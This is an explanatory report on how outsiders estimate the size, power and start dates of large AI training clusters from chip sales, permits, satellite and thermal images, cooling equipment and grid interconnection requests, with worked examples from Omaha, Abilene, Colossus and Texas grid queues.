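# Physical signs of large AI training clusters as public indicators

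## What a large AI cluster shows to the outside

An AI cluster is a large set of AI chips wired together to train or run AI models, in one building or several close together. The companies that train the strongest models own or rent the largest clusters and publish only some of the details, but outsiders can observe much of the rest. The biggest sites now draw as much electricity as a large city, need local permits, and have most of their cooling machinery outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Researchers, investors, journalists and neighbors use these physical signs to estimate how much computing a site holds and when it will start operating. Governments could use the same signs to monitor each other's AI programs.

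### Why training takes so many chips

Training a model means running it over a very large body of data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that training a recent leading model takes around 10²⁶ simple arithmetic operations. In the field, "compute" means both the number of operations chips have performed and the number they can perform per second.

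Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 8-bit precision common in leading training runs. At that rate, one H100 would take about 1,600 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand would take about six days, or a few weeks at the speeds real training runs achieve. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 chips of an older type, and xAI (now SpaceXAI) trained Grok 4 in 2025 on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. The chips have to exchange results constantly during a run, so companies have preferred to pack them close together.

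Besides training models, a cluster runs experiments and serves finished models to users. At three developers for which Ostrovsky gives figures (OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai), the final training run used less than a quarter of the computing budget for research and development.

Because chips differ, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the number of H100s that would match a given set of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides a site's peak operations per second by the H100's peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵. These totals usually cover a whole site. Epoch AI counts buildings as one AI data center if they share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. A site's total is therefore an upper limit on the largest cluster inside it.

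### The traces, from factory to waste heat

The first outward sign of a large AI cluster is the sale of its chips. A few companies, including Nvidia, Google and Amazon, design most of these chips, and sales are recorded in company accounts. Analysts can use these records to estimate how many chips exist and who bought them, but seldom where they are. Epoch AI assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale.

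Technicians mount the chips in servers and the servers in racks. One of Nvidia's current racks holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so the operator has to install liquid cooling with large outdoor equipment, which is visible from outside even though the racks are not.

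A large AI cluster appears in public records before there is anything to photograph. A developer buys land, asks the county to rezone it and applies for permits, often through a company with an unfamiliar name. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* reports that Meta used a holding company called Wildcat LLC, and that a Texas air-permit database held 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project under the name Longhorn Data Center. Once work on the site begins, free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, at ten meters per pixel, are good enough to show when the land was cleared and when a large building went up. The finished hall is a big box with a flat, pale roof, easy to confuse with a warehouse. Loading bays and trucks along the edges, with no power or cooling equipment, suggest that the building is a warehouse.

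A cluster's power supply produces evidence in both documents and equipment. The developer files an interconnection request, which is an application to connect a large new user or producer of electricity to the grid. It may also sign a power-purchase agreement, which is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a named producer. A substation next to the halls lowers the grid's voltage. In the United States it usually looks like a gray slab covered with metal frames and boxes, but in China and the Gulf it may be inside a building. Some operators also generate electricity at or beside the data center (on-site power), usually with gas turbines whose round exhaust stacks are visible from above. Almost all operators keep rows of diesel generators for emergencies. Because turbines and diesel generators pollute, they normally need air permits in the United States, and the permit applications list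 the number and size of the machines.

Cooling equipment is the most informative outdoor sign. Liquid carries heat from metal plates on the chips to water, which releases it outside through cooling towers with a few wide fans or boxy chillers with many small ones. An analyst can count the fans to estimate how much power the computers use. Amazon's standard buildings are an exception because they can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside.

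Once the chips are running, the remaining outward sign is heat. Ordinary photographs show little change after construction ends, and a full car park shows only that people are on site. Thermal cameras could give better evidence that a cluster is operating. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that measures heat at up to 3.5 meters per pixel, but leaves its use on data centers to future research. For now, Epoch AI sometimes uses drone footage, including thermal footage, to tell whether a site has started up.

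The amount of warning these signs give depends on the builder. The largest sites typically go from empty land to operation in under two years, and paperwork appears before construction begins. xAI reportedly built Colossus 1, its first cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days.

### From a chip count to megawatts

IT power is the power a data center can supply to its computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by its IT power, so a PUE of 1.2 means overheads add 20% to IT power. Operators usually report PUE as an average over a year. Epoch AI uses peak PUE because cooling draws the most power on hot days. It assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence.

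When the number of chips is known, the estimate takes two steps:

IT power = chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The factor of 1.14 allows for computing equipment outside the AI servers themselves. Take 100,000 H100 chips. Nvidia lists a maximum draw of about 10.2 kilowatts for its server with eight of them, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Then:

100,000 × 1.275 kW × 1.14 ≈ 145 MW of IT power

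145 MW × 1.2 ≈ 174 MW in total, or 145 MW × 1.4 ≈ 203 MW

As a rough comparison, Colossus 1 started up in August 2024 and reached about 100,000 H100e in early September, according to Epoch AI. Ostrovsky gives a figure of 140 MW for the data center that xAI brought online in 122 days.

An outsider more often has to estimate chips from power, and the result depends heavily on the type of chip. Nvidia's newer GB200 chip draws 1,200 watts against the H100's 700, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. With servers and other computing equipment included, each GB200 needs about 2.1 kilowatts, so the same 145 MW would feed only about 70,000 of them. But each does more computing. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that, according to Epoch AI's notes, Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis cluster, had 110,000 of these chips in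 operation in late 2025. Epoch AI rated the site at about 280,000 H100e, or roughly 2.5 per chip. At that rate, the 145 MW site would hold about 175,000 H100e. An observer who measured its power perfectly but guessed the wrong chip would misjudge its computing capacity by three quarters.

### How fast the largest sites grow

Since mid-2024 the record for IT power at a single site has doubled about every 10 months, and the record for computing capacity about every 7, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Over a year that is roughly a 2.3-fold rise in power and a 3.3-fold rise in computing. Better chips account for most of the gap between the two. A selection from Epoch AI's list of record holders:

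| Date | Site | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion, Nebraska | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 690,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,100,000 |

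Record cluster size grows in jumps, not as smoothly as the doubling times suggest. Projections from June 2026 put the next clear record in October 2027, when Google's Goodnight site in Texas would reach 2 million H100e. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would pass it a month later with 3.5 million.

The largest AI data center by power and the largest by computing capacity are different sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, and Colossus 2 second, with 946 MW. Colossus 2 has more computing capacity, at 1.11 million H100 equivalents against 818,000, because the two sites use different chips. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, while data centers typically consume 60–80% of their power capacity. The capacity figures are estimates, and about four in five are within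 a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so they can't show which of two sites 10% apart is larger.

### Triggers and checks

Whether that precision is enough depends on the use. One possible use is in a conditional agreement, which binds one party only if a stated fact is true, often a fact about what the other party does.

A trigger is an observable fact that brings such a commitment into force or ends it. Suppose one country announces that it will keep every AI site on its territory below 2 gigawatts (2,000 MW) of IT power for as long as its rival has no site above that size. If satellite images then show a 3-gigawatt site operating in the rival country, the commitment lapses, even though the rival never promised to limit its own sites.

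A check is an observation that tests whether a party is keeping a commitment already in force. The Federation of American Scientists report describes one in Memphis, where xAI was offered permits in 2024 for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus. In April 2025, photographs from a light aircraft flight commissioned for the check showed 35 turbines. Residents complained, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and in July it obtained approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12.

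The Memphis check was relatively easy because the limit was on a number of objects, and those objects stood in the open. A rival state could not send a light aircraft, but in the report's judgment, satellite images would have been enough to count them. A limit on IT power is harder to check because outside observers can only estimate it. If an estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, a 1.5-gigawatt site could look like a 2.1-gigawatt one. In the hypothetical case above, that false alarm would release the first country from its promise.

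### Who gathers the signals

Most of the public evidence comes from a handful of organizations with different purposes. Epoch AI publishes the most detailed open database. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the database, which then covered 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. It now covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its share of the world total at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The width of that interval roughly reflects the uncertainty in the world total.

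SemiAnalysis tracks over 5,000 facilities in its *Datacenter Industry Model*, using property records, permits, satellite images and freedom-of-information requests. It shows the results only to clients, who are cloud companies, equipment makers and investors that want to know which projects will be late. Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, needed three people and most of a summer to assemble its first list of 500 planned American data centers.

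The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group that has long analyzed satellite images of nuclear sites, has checked company announcements against photographs. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The federation acknowledges in its report that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures", but later images showed the visible steelwork nearing completion only around August.

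Much of the evidence comes from local sources. For example, a reporter hears a developer request a zoning change at a county meeting, or a residents' group or environmental law group pays for a flight over a site. Epoch AI learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times, searched satellite images of the county, and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. This work depends on open permit files and a free local press, and most of the sites in the database are in the United States. Even there, the contracts that determine which AI company uses a building, and how much of it, are often secret.

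## Estimating a cluster's size from satellite images

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a data center must remove that heat to keep its chips running. Epoch AI bases its size estimates on this constraint. Its analysts find a data center, date its construction, count the cooling machines outside, and use the count to estimate the site's electric power and then its number of chips. Satellite images are good evidence for every step up to the power estimate, but they show almost nothing about which chips use that power.

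### Finding a site and dating it

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story or another database, and seldom by scanning images. It learned of the Goodnight site in Texas, for example, from the data company Aterio. If the source names only a city or county, an analyst searches the area in Google Earth and Sentinel-2 images for freshly cleared land and large new buildings. If that fails, analysts use AI tools to search permit files and other documents for an address. They have also found sites by chance, coming across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that searching images without a tip about where to look would generally work, because even very large data centers can look too ordinary to pick out.

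Epoch AI distinguishes data centers from warehouses and factories by looking for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation together. This combination less reliably distinguishes them from other heavy users of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, cites an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW and as much as 500 MW at a single site. A 500 MW mine needs power and cooling on the scale of a large AI cluster, but its owner has less reason to buy diesel generators because shutting down during a power cut costs little.

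Ordinary cloud data centers also have all three features, but an AI cluster may have noticeably more cooling for its floor area because its racks draw much more power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that AI cooling equipment might look different, but predicts that a state that wanted to cheat could hide the difference fairly easily.

Analysts can date the construction using only free images. Sentinel-2 photographs the same spot about every five days, as the Center for Progressive Reform (CPR), an American policy group, explained in a 2026 webinar on downloading the images. Clouds spoil many of them, so CPR's sample code searches a 30-day window for the clearest one and places it beside an image from a year earlier. The satellite passes about 120 times during a 20-month building project. Even if most passes are cloudy, an analyst can usually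 date the clearing of the land or the closing of a roof to within a few weeks. The gaps between clear images are longer in very rainy regions, where the Federation of American Scientists considers cloud a significant barrier.

Counting fans requires much sharper pictures, at 30 cm per pixel or finer. The federation gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent high-resolution image of a site costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Monthly pictures of one site could therefore cost from a few thousand to tens of thousands of dollars a year, which a government can easily afford but is a lot for a residents' group. Older images are often free, but the user can't choose the date. Even specialists buy few high-resolution images. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, its file on a Google data center in Nebraska, lists five for a project that began in 2021.

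It is harder to tell when a finished building starts operating. At Omaha, Epoch AI judged that Building 1 was running by April 2024 because its roof had been complete for six months and the equipment around it had looked complete for five. It estimated a start date of June 30, 2026 for Building 3, based on a mid-May image showing little work left. Such dates could easily be wrong by a month or two.

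### From fans to chips

The cooling estimate begins with the type of machine. In a close-up of Stargate Abilene, the OpenAI and Oracle data center in Texas, Epoch AI saw a row of rectangular units with 24 fans each and recognized them as air-cooled chillers. Using specifications for hundreds of commercial products, Epoch AI worked out how cooling capacity depends on the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit, with separate models for chillers and towers. The capacity of one unit times the number of units gives the heat the site can shed. One formula turns that into IT power:

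IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computing equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. A site's cooling capacity therefore falls between its IT power and its total power, so the overhead must lie between 1 and the peak PUE (usually 1.2 for a large cloud company). The formula also assumes that the owner installed about as much cooling as the computers need at full load. Spare cooling units make the estimate too high, and an analyst can't tell from a still image which units are spare or how fast the fans turn.

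A second formula leads from IT power to the number of chips:

Chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each AI server. IT overhead is the same factor of 1.14 as before. For chips other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI multiplies the two into a single factor of 1.74, which it takes from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 server.

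Here is the whole chain for an imaginary building of a large cloud company, with 110 MW of cooling capacity, a cooling overhead of 1.1 and GB200 chips that each draw 1.2 kilowatts and count as about 2.5 H100e:

110 MW / 1.1 = 100 MW of IT power

100 MW × 1.2 = 120 MW in total

100 MW / (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 48,000 chips

48,000 × 2.5 ≈ 120,000 H100e

Epoch AI infers that the chips are GB200s from its estimates of which company owned which chips at the time, because the photograph doesn't show the chip type. It assumes a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs, Google's own chips, for a Google building that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft building ready by mid-2025. The inference could become circular, because Epoch AI's figures for xAI's chips come from its own analysis of xAI's sites. But Epoch AI says it uses only ownership data that doesn't depend on the sites in question.

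Even an announced chip count can mislead. A GB200 module contains two B200 processors, and people in the industry use the names loosely, so a careless reader can be off by a factor of two. (The calculation above counts each processor as one chip.)

### Omaha and Abilene

Google's Omaha site offers a rare chance to compare a fan count with an official figure. Beside one building, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model put their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gave the flow of water through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, three gallons per minute make one "cooling tower ton", which equals 4,396 watts of heat:

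144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but this comparison tests only the estimate of cooling capacity from the fans. Estimating IT power from cooling capacity looks much less reliable at the same site. If 210.5 MW of cooling served computers running at full load, an overhead between 1 and 1.2 would imply 175 to 210 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI lists 79 MW per building.

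Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference. Spare cooling towers may account for part of it. At another site with seven towers per building, Epoch AI saw water vapor rising from five of the seven and concluded that the buildings were running close to full capacity. But five sevenths of 210 MW is still 150 MW, so idle towers alone can't explain the difference. Epoch AI also gives 79 MW for buildings at that site, where it had a permit application with data on the backup generators. The figure may therefore come from documents about a standard building design. An analyst with only the photograph and the formula would have estimated the building's IT power at more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

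Omaha also shows how much depends on the chips. Epoch AI assigns the same IT power to each of the five buildings it expects there, but the computing capacity that each one adds differs tenfold:

| Building | Start of operation | IT power added | Computing capacity added (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
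| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The increase comes entirely from the assumption that later buildings hold newer chips. A building with 40,000 H100e and one with 111,000 would each have seven similar towers and look much the same from above. Estimates for existing buildings also vary. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* gives 108,000 H100e for the first two buildings, while the Omaha file gives 88,000, though both list 158 MW of IT power.

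Epoch AI had more to work with at Abilene, which is unusually well documented because its developer, Crusoe, published information on both its power capacity and its chips. Even so, Epoch AI's six estimates of one building's total power ranged from 139 to 190 MW, with the highest 37% above the lowest. Some came from direct reports and others from the building's cooling and chip models. After comparing them, Epoch AI settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. It based this choice on the quality of the sources rather than on the midpoint of the range, which is about 165 MW. Epoch AI trusts calculations from a known number of chips more than calculations from cooling equipment, but chip numbers are harder to get.

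### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity of two sites, and its model's estimates were very close for both. For other sites, it compared the model's results with a reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and they fell between 77% and 118% of the reference. These comparisons overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data after larger errors at first. A stricter test would use sites that were not used in the adjustment. Based on product specifications, a cooling machine's real capacity can be as much as double or half the model's figure, depending on operating conditions, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

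Epoch AI's margin for IT power is a factor of 1.4, which covers 80% of its figures. An estimate of 100 MW therefore means a range of 71 to 140 MW, with a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside it. If the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 95% of estimates would be within a factor of about 1.7 of the true figure, and about one in a hundred would be wrong by more than a factor of two. Large errors are probably more common than that, because the worst ones come from misreading the equipment.

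Misidentifying cooling equipment can greatly inflate an estimate of a data center's power use. Epoch AI mistook the equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and its model for those towers gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The analysts realized that no building of that size could use so much power. They later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers, which remove far less heat for the same fan area. If the mistake had only doubled the estimate, they might have added the wrong figure to their database without noticing.

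Counting fans doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its cooling model. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power per rack. For now, this is a large gap in the model, because Amazon is one of the two companies behind New Carlisle, the site with the most IT power on Epoch AI's list.

Floor area is an obvious substitute when power figures are missing. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) covers 2,132 American data centers and estimates missing power figures with a statistical model in which floor area is by far the most important input. The model explained 77% of the variation in power capacity. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses the same relationship for the largest sites. A person checked each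 address against aerial photographs, some of which were out of date. Floor area works for data centers that resemble one another, but it is a poor guide to a new AI cluster, which has far more power capacity in the same space.

Images taken during construction can help with buildings of any design. The Federation of American Scientists points out that before the roof goes on, the layout of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the hall will hold. To estimate power from that layout, an analyst must still guess the power per rack, and needs a clear image from the few weeks when the layout is visible.

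### Ajman, Colossus and the case against satellites

The federation's 2026 study comes closest to an outside review of these methods, although its author had worked on Epoch AI's database. The author, a trained image analyst, followed one data center through construction and examined another that was already running, using mostly free or published images. Two sites are too few to estimate an error rate, but the study shows which kinds of questions analysts can answer well from images.

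The site under construction was Khazna's data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, planned as 20 halls of 5 MW each. On October 15, 2024, the company announced that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the outline of the site and disturbed soil, so the announcement was accurate. An image from May, five months before the announcement, had already shown two fenced construction yards.

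Khazna promised completion within 15 months and operation by the third quarter of 2025. Satellite images from the following spring and summer, including those that contradicted its claim about the steel structures, showed that it could not meet that schedule. By April 2025, the company itself was giving December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase.

The revised date of December 2026 is typical. It would be 26 months after the groundbreaking, and the federation says most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. At Omaha, the first building started up about 28 months after workers began clearing the land, and Building 3 took 20 months from foundation to operation. xAI's reported 122 days for Colossus 1 is far shorter, so an analyst relying on typical schedules would have badly misjudged it. Images can also reveal delays, as at Fairwater in Wisconsin, where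 Epoch AI saw that construction of the second phase had stopped in January 2025, which suggested a later finish than the company had planned.

The study's other site was Colossus 1, in Memphis. The city's utility had published a satellite image labeling an 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one. In a later image, the Federation of American Scientists found a third substation about as large as the 150 MW one and inferred that it had the same capacity. This matched the utility's announcements that xAI was receiving 150 MW and would get another 150 MW through the new substation. The inference required a labeled substation nearby for comparison.

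The estimate based on cooling equipment was much less precise for Colossus. The site has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and Epoch AI calculated its power at roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The study correctly describes the two as in line with each other, but a range that wide would also have fitted a published figure of 220 or 480 MW.

According to the federation, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI hardware, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from the images. The federation replies that images can't show chips, but can independently confirm construction progress and visible equipment and support broad estimates of capacity.

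The two positions are closer than they sound because they cover different ranges of sites. Heim and Pilz asked about the spread of computing power in general, which includes modest sites in ordinary buildings, while the federation limits its claims to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. For sites that large, later work has weakened the objection about power, since Epoch AI can usually estimate capacity to within a factor of 1.4. But capacity is the most power a site can use, and a half-empty building has the same fans as a full one. The objection about chips still stands. Epoch AI takes the chip type from ownership data, and the Omaha buildings show how much the final estimate depends on it.

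### Signs that a site is running

Ordinary photographs can show some evidence that a building is in use. Cooling towers that evaporate water give off vapor, and at one site Epoch AI assumed that two buildings were operating because two images showed vapor above their towers. Both images were taken in winter, when cold air makes vapor easier to see. A lack of visible vapor on a hot day would be weak evidence that a building is idle, and air-cooled chillers don't produce vapor at all.

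Thermal cameras would in principle work on any design, because the walls and roofs of the halls, the chillers and the substations all give off heat when the computers are working. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the thermal satellite HotSat-2 should be able to show such features. At 3.5 meters per pixel, one of the big fans at Omaha would be less than two pixels wide. That should be enough to tell a warm tower from a cold one, but not to count the small fans on a chiller.

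The evidence so far comes from SatVu, the British company that owns the satellite. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, an advertisement for investors, promises to detect the date when a data center goes live. The company has also claimed that its images can show which substations and cooling systems are under load, according to DataCentreNews UK. Its main public example is a picture of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, which SatVu (2025) released with the promise of "near-real-time activity" inside the site. The space news outlet Payload reported that the picture came from SatVu's previous satellite, HotSat-1, before its camera failed. One image of a site already known to be running doesn't show how often the method would detect a start-up or mistakenly report one. A proper test would compare thermal images of many sites with their metered electricity use.

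*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) measured pollution from the gas turbines that power Colossus 2. The researchers used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that maps nitrogen dioxide over the contiguous United States every hour. Each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 km, so TEMPO cannot distinguish individual buildings or turbines. The researchers combined two weeks of observations at a time, rotating each observation to a common wind direction so that the faint plumes lined up. They then subtracted the pollution pattern from before the turbines arrived.

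The turbines began running in late 2025, and the first plume appeared in the data that December, at 530 ± 220 kg of nitrogen oxides per hour. Emissions then rose, averaging 870 kg per hour after February 2026 and peaking at about 1,250 in August. To calibrate the method, the team tested it on seven American power plants with continuous emissions monitors. The satellite figures were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so the team scaled up its results for Colossus 2 to match. Emissions rose later than the number of installed turbines, so the team concludes that xAI was running only part of the fleet, which a count of turbines in a photograph could not have shown.

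It would be hard to estimate a site's electricity with this method, and harder still to estimate its computing. Gauld and colleagues calculated that the turbines without pollution controls emit about 0.93 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, but they divided the emissions by the installed capacity to get that figure, so using it to estimate the same site's power would be circular. At a different site, the answer would depend on how clean the turbines are and how hard they run.

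Other satellites could extend such measurements beyond the United States, but only to sites with high-emission turbines. xAI has a permit to build 41 permanent turbines with catalytic filters, which should emit about 47 kg per hour in total, too little for this method to detect. A cluster that draws power from the grid produces an exhaust plume only when its backup generators run.

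## Permits, grid requests and power contracts

Before a company builds a data center, it has to tell local officials and its electricity supplier what it plans to build, and in the United States much of this paperwork is public. The documents can give a site's address, owner and intended size before workers clear the land and construction becomes visible in satellite images. But companies change or abandon many of their plans, and some run equipment before they have permission for it.

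### Air permits

The air permit for a site's diesel generators and gas turbines is usually the most useful local document for estimating the site's power. The company applies to a state or county agency, which often posts the file online. The file must list the machines, and Epoch AI has also found blueprints, addresses, owners' names and the number of planned buildings in these files. Companies normally need the permit before they install the machines, so the application should appear well before the site starts up.

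An outsider can estimate a site's IT power from the generators listed in its permit application. Suppose the application lists 48 diesel generators of 3 MW each, or 144 MW in total. If they can power the whole site and the peak PUE is 1.2, the site has about 120 MW of IT power.

The assumption that the generators can carry the whole site is becoming less safe. Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak load, and increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. This is probably because training software regularly saves its progress, so after a power cut the company only has to repeat some work, whereas a bank's data center can't stop without cutting off customers. If the 48 generators covered only half the load, the site would have about 240 MW of IT power. The estimate can also be too high, because owners install spare generators and get permits for buildings they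 never build.

### Building, water and tax records

A building permit describes the structure and usually lists its address, floor area and estimated construction cost. The city or county issues it shortly before work begins, so it gives less warning than a rezoning request. Floor area is also a poor guide to how much electricity an AI cluster uses.

Water permits are more informative about power, but only at sites that cool with water. Like fan counts, they are limited because they reflect the capacity of the cooling towers, which at Google's Omaha site was far more than the computers seem to need.

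Tax records can reveal the planned investment. A company that wants a county to waive part of its property taxes has to ask elected officials, who vote in public. Texas law requires a notice at least 30 days before the vote, with the names of the property owner and applicant, the location, a general description of the project and its estimated cost. Epoch AI cites one such tax abatement agreement, for a data center in Goodnight, Texas, by the developer Crusoe.

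An analyst can roughly convert cost into power. Epoch AI assumes that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. A stated investment of $1.2 billion would therefore mean about 100 MW if it covers only the construction, but about 32 MW if it includes the chips. Agreements differ on what they count as "investment", so the analyst has to check the definition first.

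### Requests to join the grid

Developers usually file interconnection requests with the local utility, stating the location, peak demand and desired start date. They can file years before that date. In late 2025, when requests in Texas totaled just over 200 GW, most applicants wanted to start by the second quarter of 2028, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. Eighty of the projects were for more than 1 GW each, and 1 GW is about the power of the largest AI data center today.

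The Texas total has since more than doubled. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, tracks requests from every site with a peak demand above 75 MW. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* put the total at 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025. Walton's (2026) *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* put it at an estimated 474 GW by August 2026. That is more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met, 85.5 GW (ERCOT, 2026). Data centers account for nearly 90% of the requested demand (ERCOT, 2026).

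ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April 2026 had peak demand reaching 368 GW in 2032, but ERCOT itself considers the forecast wrong because of the large number of data center requests, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. In June, ERCOT officials cautioned that the total of large-load requests means far less than it appears to, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*.

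Duplicate requests are one reason that the power requested can exceed what data centers end up using. A request costs little compared with the value of getting power early, so a company that plans one data center may apply at several sites and build where it gets connected first. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* describes many of the requests as "phantom" loads from large cloud companies that are shopping around. Blockspace's *ERCOT confronts AI boom with grid overhaul in 2026* says that some companies file for the same capacity with several electricity providers. Neither source estimates how many requests are duplicates.

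Load that has arrived is easier to measure. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unsigned website that compiles ERCOT's slides, shows that by March 2026 ERCOT had approved 9.0 GW to switch on and had observed 3.9 GW in use. The load in use was 0.9% of the requests ERCOT was tracking in May. Most of those requests were less than a year and a half old, so this figure does not mean that 99% of projects fail.

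Older requests allow a fairer comparison. In September 2022 ERCOT was tracking about 38 GW of requests. Three and a half years later, longer than most data centers take to build, the load in use was only about a tenth of that, even counting any projects that applied later. Some of the difference may come from buildings that are still filling up, because ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) counts a running project by the highest demand it has reached so far, not by the amount it requested.

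A queue therefore measures the amount of power that companies want, and it can grow without anyone building a cluster. The requests in it are also hard to connect to particular sites. According to lli-radar, the only public record of the Texas requests is a series of slide decks with totals, so an outsider can't look up individual projects.

Texas may soon have better figures. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers in the queue. The audit covers 250 to 300 projects with a combined demand of about 200 GW (ABC13 Houston, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*, 2026). ERCOT is checking which of them are ready to build and, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026), hopes to finish by the end of the year.

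### Federal rules

Requests outside Texas are more scattered. States have long treated data centers as retail customers, so local utilities have handled most applications under state rules. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, covers the dense group of data centers in northern Virginia. In June 2026 its rulebook still had no specific provisions for connecting large users (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). In California the companies that own the power lines manage the requests, each with its own requirements. An analyst who wanted a national total would have to combine lists with different definitions of a request, and would count some projects twice.

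The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, is pushing for more uniform rules. On June 18, 2026, it ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees, which do not include ERCOT, to justify or change their rules for large users. The orders suggest defining a large user as a new customer with peak demand of at least 50 MW that connects at more than 69 kilovolts. Wilson and Li explain that FERC wants applicants to meet milestones and commit more money as their projects advance, which should deter speculative requests. It also wants grid operators to publish the cost of the grid upgrades that large users need. A list of upgrades would help outsiders because a new high-voltage line to an empty field is a good sign that someone has made a firm commitment.

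These changes have not yet taken full effect. In November 2026 the grid operators filed their proposals, and PJM asked to study large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The month before, FERC had rejected most of another PJM plan, which would have let PJM cut power to large users that had not brought new generation to match their demand. One objection was that the plan intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

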